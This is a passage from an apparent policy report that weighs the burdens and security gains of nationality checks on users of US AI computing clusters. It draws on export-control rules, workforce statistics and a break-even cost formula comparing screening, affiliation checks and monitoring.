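Supporters of screening can accept all three limits and reply that no defence has to work alone. GAO concluded that no single government action would prevent transfers of sensitive technology. A nationality check can stop some thieves before they get in, while access limits and monitoring catch some of the others.

The reply is sound, but it also means that each layer prevents less theft than it would alone. In the example with five thieves, suppose that monitoring catches half of those who get in. Without the screen, an average of 2.5 thieves would succeed. With it, two would get in and an average of one would succeed. The screen would prevent 1.5 thefts, half as many as it would without monitoring. It would prevent even fewer if it mostly caught clumsy thieves whom monitoring would have caught anyway.

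Supporters also argue that a check is useful even if rivals can get around it, because doing so takes time and adds risk. A foreign intelligence service that can no longer place a student may have to spend longer recruiting a citizen or risk a hack that alerts the victim. Delay is valuable in AI because a chip design can be out of date within a few years.

How much harder a nationality check makes it to obtain a method depends on the other ways of getting it. If the method is already in a published paper, screening people gains nothing. If it is recorded only in unpublished files and known only to a few engineers, the next-best way to get it may be much slower and more expensive. This favours strict checks on the few jobs with access to such secrets over checks on everyone in a field. It is also consistent with the East German evidence that most of the damage came from a small number of reports.

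Governments can also penalize recipients of stolen technology. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities over the Ding case, including Zhisuan and its backer, the investment firm MiraclePlus. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. Such sanctions don't burden other Chinese researchers, but they may have little effect on a Chinese investor that raises no money from Americans.

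## Which users a nationality check on AI compute would reach

The cluster in the worked example had 5,000 foreign users. The number on a real cluster depends partly on how its operator defines "foreign". Figures on AI talent may count people who are foreign-born, educated abroad, foreign nationals or nationals of countries of concern. Federal education surveys use the term "temporary visa holders" for foreign nationals. Studies of conference authors often classify people by the country of their first degree, because online CVs list degrees but rarely citizenship. An American who went to college in Toronto would therefore count as educated abroad but would pass a nationality check.

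### How large each group is

According to CSET, more than half of the US AI workforce and about two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related fields were born abroad. These figures come from data that run to about 2018. Elsewhere, CSET describes the same two-thirds of graduate students as international students. International students normally hold student visas, so the graduate figure is better read as the share of students who are foreign nationals.

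At that time, about 50,000 international students a year finished graduate degrees in AI-related fields at US universities, including 44,000 master's students and 3,000 doctoral students. A check on every foreign national at a university would therefore mostly reach master's students.

In 2024, temporary visa holders earned 58% of US doctorates in computer and information sciences, and citizens and permanent residents earned 37%, according to ITIF's *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025). Across all of science and engineering, temporary visa holders earned 33% to 35% of doctorates from 2012 to 2021. ITIF's *China Welcomes STEM Talent While the United States Pushes It Away* (2025) puts their share at 36% in 2024. A check on AI compute would therefore reach a much larger share of young researchers than the same check in a typical science department.

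Science postdocs are more likely than science graduate students to be foreign nationals. In 2022, visa holders made up 55% of the postdocs and 37% of the graduate students, according to FASEB (2025), a federation of biological research societies.

A check on foreign nationals would miss foreign-born people who are already citizens or permanent residents. In 2022, temporary visa holders received 35% of all US doctorates and 75% of those awarded to immigrants, according to federal data in *Immigrants in U.S. Doctoral Programs*, a report from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration. Immigrants therefore received about 47% of all doctorates, and a quarter of these immigrants were already citizens or permanent residents. That share grows after graduation as more of them get green cards.

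The best data on established AI researchers record where they studied. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* summarises a Paulson Institute count based on authors at NeurIPS, the conference that Sheehan and Zhuang also used. Of those working at US institutions in 2022, 38% earned their first degree in China, 37% in the United States and 25% elsewhere, so about 63% earned it abroad.

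In 2019 the shares were 27% from China, 31% from the United States and 42% from elsewhere. By 2022 the Chinese and American shares had both grown and the share from all other countries had fallen by 17 points, though ITIF presents the change as growing dependence on China. A check limited to countries of concern would therefore have covered a larger part of the foreign-educated group in 2022 than in 2019.

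Immigrants can make up an even larger share of a leading company's team. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, by Metz and Tan, reports that Meta named 11 researchers when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All 11 were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China. Eleven star recruits are weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Meta also received approval for about 6,300 H-1B visas in 2025, second only to Amazon. Everyone on an H-1B is a foreign national, but the figure covers all of Meta's work, not only AI.

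### Nationals of countries of concern

The US government's centre for science statistics (NCSES, 2025) counted 44,450 temporary visa holders who earned US doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019. In 2023, 73% of them still lived in the United States, so most would be potential users of American computing years after they graduated.

NCSES's *Residence of 2017–19 U.S. S&E doctorate recipients on temporary visas* reports 15,800 graduates from China (36% of the total), 5,750 from India (13%) and 4,050 from the Middle East, including some from Iran. Russians barely affect the total. They received only 113 US doctorates in all fields in 2024, according to NCSES's *Top 40 countries or economies of origin of temporary visa holders*.

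Between 36% and 45% of these foreign graduates came from the four usual countries of concern. The upper figure assumes that everyone from the Middle East was Iranian, so it is certainly too high.

If the same mix held among 2024's computing graduates, nationals of the four countries earned between 21% and 26% of US computing doctorates that year. This estimate is rough because computing may attract a different mix from the rest of science. The mix may also have changed, although NCSES's *Nearly Half of 2023 U.S. Doctorate Recipients with Temporary Visas* shows that China and India together supplied nearly half of the foreign graduates in 2023, about the same share as in 2017–19.

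If a cluster's 1,000 users were a cross-section of new computing PhD graduates, a check on foreign nationals would reach about 580 of them, and a check on nationals of the four countries would reach between 210 and 260.

| Measure | Share | Population | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-born | More than half | US AI workforce | About 2018 | CSET |
| Foreign-born | About 47% | New US doctorates, all fields | 2022 | Calculated from the Center for Immigration Studies |
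| Foreign-born | 11 of 11 | Meta's first superintelligence researchers | 2025 | Metz and Tan |
| Educated abroad | About 63% | NeurIPS authors at US institutions | 2022 | Calculated from ITIF |
| Foreign national | About two-thirds | US graduate students in AI-related fields | About 2018 | CSET |
| Foreign national | 58% | New US doctorates in computing | 2024 | ITIF |
| Foreign national | 36% | New US doctorates in science and engineering | 2024 | ITIF |
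| National of a country of concern | 21–26% | New US doctorates in computing | 2024 | Estimated from NCSES and ITIF |

The evidence is weakest for company staff, who use most of the largest clusters. The workforce figure is old and based on birthplace, so it gives only an upper limit on how many employees a citizenship check would reach.

### Why the choice of measure matters

Metz and Tan give the Meta researchers' birthplaces but not their current citizenship. A check on foreign nationals could therefore have reached anywhere from none to all 11 of them, and a check on nationals of countries of concern anywhere from none to seven.

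How long someone remains a foreign national depends on the queue for green cards. CSET cites an estimate that an Indian with a new AI doctorate whose employer sponsored a green card would wait about 50 years without immigration reform. That researcher could spend a whole career as a foreign national, while a colleague from a country with a short queue might no longer be subject to the check within a few years. A rule on all foreign nationals would thus especially burden Indians, even though India is not one of the countries of concern at which the rule is mainly aimed.

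The same rule would miss every naturalised citizen and permanent resident, and so might have missed Linwei Ding.

Fear of the check may affect many more people than the check itself, as Flynn and colleagues' results for probable Chinese-Americans suggest. If so, the number of people who changed their behaviour could be closer to the foreign-born total than to the number of foreign nationals, and some of them could be American-born researchers of Chinese descent.

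Metz and Tan report that many Chinese researchers are wary of leaving the United States because officials might not let them back in. They also describe Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher who left Anthropic for Google partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. This is a single case and concerns a company's statements, but it shows a researcher changing jobs partly over perceived hostility, even though no rule required him to.

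### Using a computer and receiving technology

US export law treats using a machine's computing power differently from receiving the technology behind it. In response to a company's 2008 inquiry, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said that providing computing capacity is not subject to its export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore does not have to ask for the user's nationality.

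The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the reasoning to hosted software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). BIS concluded that no export of software takes place when a foreign user runs a program on an American server without downloading it, but that there may still be an export of technology. Under the 2009 opinion, for example, the ordinary export rules apply if a provider supplies unpublished manuals, plans or consulting that teach a customer how to use the system.

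For the Chinese doctoral student from the earlier examples, logging in to a cluster in the United States, the results would be:

| What the student does | Deemed-export licence |
|---|---|
| Trains a model with public code | Not needed |
| Runs a compiled program on the cluster | Not needed |
| Reads unpublished technical instructions from the operator | Needed if the instructions contain technology that requires a licence for China |
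| Reads controlled source code or chip designs stored on the cluster | Needed if sending them to China would require a licence |

The power of the machine makes no difference in any of these cases.

The customer who stores controlled files on a rented cluster, not the company that runs the machines, is generally responsible for complying with export controls. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) describes another BIS opinion, under which cloud providers need no deemed-export licence for foreign-national administrators who maintain their systems. But if an American chip company keeps its designs on a rented cluster and gives the password to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the chip company may need a licence.

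The law did contain one nationality bar on computing itself. Some exporters shipped computers abroad under licence exception APP, which let them skip the usual application. In 2009 its terms barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using those computers, even remotely. The company that wrote to BIS pointed out that a cloud moves jobs between machines automatically, so nobody could tell whether a particular user had used a restricted one. BIS agreed that the bar was impractical in such cases and did not apply it. The difficulty arose because the restriction applied to individual machines, whereas an operator that verifies its account holders could check their nationality when they log in.

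Other rules can still restrict computing services. An American provider needs a licence if it knows, or is aware of a high probability, that its service will directly help a listed country develop missiles or any country develop chemical or biological weapons. For missiles, BIS told providers to consider the user's location rather than nationality. Treasury sanctions can also forbid services to particular people or countries.

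### The rule of 19 November 2026

Because computing power was not an export, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips without a licence could still rent them in a third country. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives closing this route as the purpose of a new rule, which took effect on 19 November. ("Super intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for AI, under an executive order.)

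The rule does not make computing power itself an export. It restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent them out. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a licence is necessary when three conditions hold:

1. Someone exports advanced chips, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
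2. That person knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies.
3. Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, and the rule treats Hong Kong as part of China.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that accounts for the precision of the calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Few individual researchers would rent that many. Operators must add up the capacity of data centres that they link and run as one, so they cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several of them.

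Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security will decide licence applications case by case. An operator that takes on such customers after it receives the chips will also need a licence. Operators already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one or face future export restrictions. Systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media are exempt.

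The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports them.

BIS describes the test in terms of the customer company and its owners, and its summary does not mention the citizenship of the people who log in. Data centres must investigate whether anyone located in the embargoed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) shows that the agency was already using the same test for sales of the chips themselves. This report classes the test as affiliation-based screening, with the employer's headquarters as the affiliation.

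The difference is clearest for people who work outside their own country. An American engineer at the Singapore branch of a Chinese company counts towards the threshold when the branch rents chips in Malaysia, but a Chinese engineer at a French company does not, even if both train the same kind of model in the same building.

The rule also does not cover most computing inside the United States. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the rule as targeting certain foreign data centre activities and concludes that it narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without overturning it. The new licence requirement therefore seems not to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia or a Chinese student who uses a university cluster in Texas.

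A nationality check on users in the United States would therefore be a new kind of restriction. It would reach the student in Texas, who can use the cluster freely under current export rules, but not the Chinese company in Virginia if its account holder were an American citizen.

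## Weighing burden against security gain on AI compute

A nationality check on people who use AI compute inside the United States would be new, but in October 2022 the government faced a similar choice about chip designers and decided not to check most of them.

### The exclusion of October 2022

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them, along with related technology and software. Companies that applied for a licence could normally expect a refusal. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also required Americans to get a licence before supporting the production of certain chips in China.

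The new licence requirement did not cover deemed exports. An American chip company could therefore show a controlled design to a Chinese engineer in its California office without a licence, although it needed one to send the same file to Shanghai. Iranian and North Korean engineers did not benefit because, as the National Law Review explains, separate anti-terrorism controls on the same technology still applied to deemed exports.

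A year later the Commerce Department's inspector general, who audits BIS, warned in *Management Alert* (Scott, 2023) that the exclusion could let controlled technology reach China and strengthen its military. A licence application would have given BIS the information it needed to judge whether each engineer was suitable. Without one, BIS relied partly on companies to track who saw which technology, and it did not test whether their controls worked.

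Scott (2024), in *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats*, sets out BIS's side as well. BIS had discussed the exclusion with the National Security Council, and the Departments of Defense, State and Energy had approved it. The agencies believed that access to foreign talent did more for national security than illegal transfers by Chinese employees were likely to take away. BIS also made several practical points:

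- Companies already limit access to their secrets, vet staff and use non-disclosure agreements, because a leak could ruin them or lead to prosecution.
- Chinese engineers on work visas have already passed a security check.
- Anyone who sends the technology to China still needs a licence.
- A deemed-export licence would not stop someone who is determined to smuggle a file out.

The last point is true, but it applies to every deemed-export licence, so it is not a reason for BIS to drop the requirement only for chips. The argument about incentives is better, but a company loses only its own business when a secret leaks, so it has less reason to care what China's armed forces do with the secret.

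Three weeks after the 2023 alert, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked the public about the exclusion in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It invited companies to describe how a licence requirement would affect them and how they protected their technology. Most comments supported the exclusion on the grounds that licensing would interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced staff and disrupt long-term projects, and BIS kept it. The support is not surprising, because BIS had asked businesses about a burden that would fall on them.

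The inspector general did not dispute that decision. The 2024 report recommended only that BIS act to reduce the risk of leaks, for example with a mitigation plan. BIS agreed and said it would write an action plan and was planning more outreach to the companies concerned. Outreach may help companies understand the rules, but it does not address the inspector general's main complaint, because it does not show whether the companies' controls work.

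The two positions are compatible, since BIS could keep the exclusion and also inspect companies' controls. Neither of the inspector general's documents gives an example of a leak that the exclusion caused, and BIS does not appear to have published an estimate of how many engineers companies would have lost under a licensing requirement.

This precedent counts against a nationality check on AI compute. Checking users would make the rules for using a chip stricter than the rules for engineers who see its design, even though someone who runs a job on a cluster usually sees only their own code and results.

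### The 2024 general licence

BIS had to make a similar choice in September 2024, when it put new controls on quantum computers, an advanced transistor design called "gate-all-around", and machines that print metal parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) treats nationals of China and other listed countries differently in each field:

- **Quantum computing.** Both current staff and new hires can work under a general licence, a standing permission for which nobody has to apply. The employer sends BIS an annual report with much the same information as a licence application, and must report within 30 days if the person leaves.
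- **Gate-all-around transistors.** A general licence covers only staff and contractors whom companies already employed on 6 September 2024. They may also work on future versions of the technology, and their employers must report every year. A company that hires a Chinese engineer later needs an individual licence.
- **Metal printing.** Staff who already had access keep it, but new ones need a licence. BIS said that it lacked comparable information about this field.

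BIS said that temporary residents earn more than half of US quantum-related degrees, and that a licence requirement would be "devastating" to progress in the field. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI, since temporary visa holders also earn most US computing doctorates.

The general licence moves the check to after the person has started work. If a report raises concerns, BIS can require a licence for that person to keep their access. Nobody has to wait, but the employer still has to collect the information, and the employee knows the government is watching.

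### A formula for burden and gain

The dispute over the 2022 exclusion was about whether the talent it kept was worth more than the secrets it put at risk. The same comparison for AI compute needs two formulas:

Burden = checks × (staff cost + days waited × daily cost) + false refusals × value of lost access + departures × value of a researcher

Gain = intending thieves × share caught × share not replaced × loss per theft

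"Departures" are researchers who leave the country, or never come, because of the check. The "share not replaced" is the share of catches that prevent a loss. It excludes catches of thieves whom another defence would have stopped, and catches after which the rival gets the secret another way, such as by hacking.

The loss per theft is the hardest number to estimate, so it is easier to calculate the break-even loss per theft by dividing the burden of the check by the number of thefts it prevents. The check is worth having if the average theft would do more damage than that.

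The estimates below use the cluster from the earlier detection example, with 5,000 foreign users, five of whom intend to steal something. The check catches 60% of those five, and monitoring would have stopped half of the ones caught anyway, so the check prevents 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 thefts. The second column covers checking only the 1,500 users from listed countries, who include four of the five would-be thieves. All inputs are assumptions.

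| | Every foreign national | Nationals of listed countries |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 5,000 | 1,500 |
| Staff time at $300 per check | $1.5 million | $0.45 million |
| Waiting, 30 days at $100 a day | $15 million | $4.5 million |
| False refusals at $100,000 each | $10 million (100 people) | $3 million (30 people) |
| Departures, 1% at $1 million each | $50 million (50 people) | $15 million (15 people) |
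| **Total burden** | **$76.5 million** | **About $23 million** |
| Thefts prevented | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| **Break-even loss per theft** | **$51 million** | **About $19 million** |

The narrower check is more cost-effective because it leaves out 70% of the people but only 20% of the thieves. Extending it to all other foreign nationals would cost $53.6 million more and prevent another 0.3 thefts. That would be worthwhile only if the average theft cost at least about $179 million, so a government could reasonably support the narrower check and reject the wider one.

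In both columns the burden comes to $15,300 per person checked. The size of the cluster therefore makes no difference to the break-even figure, which depends on the cost per person and on how common thieves are in the group:

$15,300 / (0.001 × 0.6 × 0.5) = $51 million

### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

The half-hour of staff time that BIS allows for a licence application would cost about $50 at $100 an hour. That covers only the form, so $300 is a reasonable allowance for the work around it. Using $50 instead would lower the burden of the wider check by less than 2%.

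The assumed 30-day wait is optimistic for an export licence. BIS took 62 days on average in 2025, and firms that export mainly to China reported a median of 210 days in the CSIS survey. A purpose-built check could be faster. The Visas Mantis check took about 15 days after its reforms.

The cost of $100 a day is based on people doing other useful work while they wait. If they could not work at all, the cost might be nearer $500 a day, and the break-even for the wider check would rise to $91 million.

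A false-refusal rate of 2% fits the record of Visas Mantis, which refused fewer than 2% of applicants, and BIS denied about 1% of university applications between 2014 and 2018. Some of those refusals may have been correct. BIS approved a smaller share of export licence applications for China. According to Scott, it approved 17,801 of the 24,048 it processed from fiscal 2018 to 2022, or 74%. The other 26% include applications that BIS returned without deciding on their merits. If a check turned away 26% of harmless users from listed countries, its break-even would rise from $19 million to $49 million.

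The estimate assumes that 1,500 users, or 30% of foreign users, come from listed countries. Among recent foreign doctoral graduates in science and engineering, the share was between 36% and 45%. With a 40% share, or 2,000 users, and the 62-day wait, the break-even for the narrower check is about $31 million.

No study has measured how many researchers leave because of a particular check. Flynn and colleagues estimated that the whole deterioration in US-China relations after 2016 lowered the share of Chinese-named graduates who took their first job in the United States by 3.6 percentage points. A check on computing would presumably have a smaller effect. The effect could be close to zero, since the Chinese-trained AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed stayed at about the historical rate.

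**Thieves.** The 1 in 1,000 is a guess, and so in part is the 1 in 6,000 derived earlier from known spies.

No good source seems to exist for the value of a researcher, the value of lost access or the loss per theft.

### What changes the answer most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were. It shows the break-even loss per theft.

| Change | Every foreign national | Nationals of listed countries |
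|---|---|---|
| None | $51 million | $19 million |
| No departures | $18 million | $7 million |
| 3.6% depart | $138 million | $52 million |
| 62-day wait | $62 million | $23 million |
| 210-day wait | $111 million | $42 million |
| 1 thief per 100 foreign users | $5 million | $2 million |
| 1 thief per 6,000 foreign users | $306 million | $115 million |
| 1 thief per 10,000 foreign users | $510 million | $191 million |

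The number of thieves matters most and is among the least certain inputs. The break-even changes a hundredfold between the highest and lowest rates in the table. A government with good intelligence about a particular cluster could justify a check there that would be wasteful elsewhere.

Departures make up about two-thirds of the burden, so speeding up the check would reduce the burden less than making it frighten fewer people. The burden also depends on who leaves. A typical new graduate may be worth less than $1 million to the country, after subtracting the value of whoever takes the job instead. But a few, such as the returnee who founded Moonshot AI, may be worth far more. If the average departure cost $10 million, the break-even would be $351 million for the wider check and $132 million for the narrower one.

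The formula does not count deterrence. If the check deterred as many thieves as it stopped, both break-even figures would halve. The formula also does not count people outside the screened group whom the check drives away. If the narrower check drove away 15 Chinese-born citizens and permanent residents as well as 15 foreign nationals, its break-even figure would rise from $19 million to about $32 million.

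Customers might leave too. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), which represents American chip companies, told BIS that foreign buyers were avoiding American products even when no rule affected them, because they feared future controls. The association wants lighter rules, but cloud customers with international staff could well react the same way.

Finally, a check can pass this test and still be unfair, because harmless people who are delayed or turned away bear much of the burden and the formula gives their losses no extra weight.

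### How much damage a theft does

Whether $19 million or $51 million is a high threshold depends on what a thief could take. Most users of a shared cluster can normally open only their own files, so they have access to little worth stealing. At the other extreme, a company's unreleased model or chip design could save a rival years of work.

Average losses are hard to estimate when a few cases cause most of the damage, as seems to have happened in East Germany's industrial espionage. If one theft in 20 cost $2 billion and the rest cost nothing, the average loss would be $100 million, which is enough to justify either check. If only one theft in 100 were that serious, the average would be $20 million, which is just enough to justify a check on listed nationals but not one on all foreign nationals.

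The best case for nationality checks on AI compute rests on the belief that AI will decide the military balance. Someone who believes this can reasonably put the damage from the worst theft far above $2 billion, and preventing such a theft even very rarely would then justify a great many delays. However, the same belief makes losing the researchers whom a check drives away more harmful, especially if they go to work for the rival. It also supports focusing checks on the few people who could commit such a theft.

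The loss can be uncertain even after a trial, as it was in the case of Linwei Ding's theft from Google.

### Narrower checks

Several other designs would check fewer people or replace the advance check. The estimates below use the same costs, catch rate and departure rate unless otherwise stated. The number of thieves each design could reach is again an assumption.

| Design | People checked in advance | Burden | Thefts prevented | Break-even loss per theft |
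|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every foreign national | 5,000 | $76.5 million | 1.5 | $51 million |
| Nationals of listed countries | 1,500 | $23 million | 1.2 | $19 million |
| Users with a listed affiliation | 200 | $3.3 million | 0.6 | $5.4 million |
| Users with access to sensitive weights or very large jobs | 100 | $1.5 million | 0.3 | $5.1 million |
| Monitoring of use | None | $5.2 million | 2.5 | $2.1 million |

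#### Checks by affiliation

Here all users, including Americans, would say who employs and funds them. The estimate assumes 10,000 users and a cost of $20 per user for the form. It also assumes that 200 users have a tie to a listed institution and that two of the five thieves are among those 200.

The design would miss the other three thieves and anyone who lied on the form or formed a tie later. It would also miss people with no suspicious tie whom Chinese officials pressured. If one of the two thieves hid the tie, the break-even would double to about $11 million, still below that of either nationality check.

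BIS already considers companies' affiliations, as in its November 2026 rule on rented chips. Since January 2026 it has also considered some exports of AI chips to China case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and safeguards on remote access among these conditions. Some operators may therefore already collect some of the information an affiliation check would need.

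#### Checks for large jobs and model weights

A government could instead check only people who run very large jobs or who can copy the weights of an advanced model. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. The table assumes that 100 people fall into these groups, including one of the five thieves.

That assumes thieves are ten times as common in this group as among foreign users generally. This is plausible, since a foreign intelligence service would try hardest to recruit people with valuable access, but the result depends on it. If thieves were no more common in this group, the break-even would be $51 million, the same as for checking everyone. The case for checking access to weights would then depend on how much more damage stealing them could do.

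A check on large jobs would miss someone who copies files, which takes hardly any computing power, and a user could evade it by splitting a large job into smaller ones. This check makes more sense as a way to stop a rival from training a powerful model on American chips. A check on access to weights would miss hackers, stolen chip designs and staff who leave with training methods in their heads.

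In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for ideas that would limit large computing jobs without screening anyone. One example was to sell AI chips in groups of up to 256, with only a slow connection to anything outside the group. Customers could use them to train small and medium-sized models but not the largest. BIS also asked what such chips would cost, how long they would take to develop and whether anyone would buy them.

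The government has tried to control weights directly. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* describes a January 2025 rule that imposed controls on closed, or unpublished, weights. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the export classification for weights. A check on people with access to weights would therefore need a new legal basis or a voluntary agreement with the companies.

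#### Monitoring of use

Monitoring looks for suspicious behaviour, such as an unusually large download or a login from two places at once, whoever the user is. The estimated cost is $3 million for software and analysts, $0.2 million for 200 false alarms at $1,000 each, and $2 million for two researchers who leave because they dislike being monitored. The estimate assumes that monitoring stops half of the five thieves, as in the earlier example.

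Monitoring imposes little burden because nobody has to wait for permission. But it can detect a theft only after it has begun, and someone has to act on what it finds, which Google was slow to do in the Ding case. A patient thief could also evade it by copying small amounts over a long time or memorising an idea. Operators that monitor too closely may see their customers' secrets.

The figures for nationality checks assume that monitoring is in place. On these assumptions, monitoring everyone could prevent 2.5 thefts for $5.2 million. Adding a check on all foreign nationals would prevent another 1.5 thefts for $76.5 million.

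#### Reports instead of licences

Another option, modelled on the 2024 general licence, is to let users from listed countries start at once and have the operator report on them every year. With no waiting and no advance refusals, the cost of checking 1,500 people falls to $450,000. But if 1% of them still left, the burden would be about $15.5 million. If reporting also stopped only half as many thieves as an advance check, the break-even would be $26 million, worse than the $19 million for the advance check. If only 0.2% left, the break-even would be less than $6 million. Reporting would be an improvement only if researchers found it much less threatening than a licence.

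#### Choosing between designs

A cheap check may have the lowest break-even but prevent too few thefts to be the best design. The check on listed nationals costs about $19.7 million more than the affiliation check and prevents another 0.6 thefts, so it is the better of the two if the average theft costs more than about $33 million. That threshold would rise to about $98 million if departures from the listed group rose from 1% to 3.6% and departures under the affiliation check did not change.
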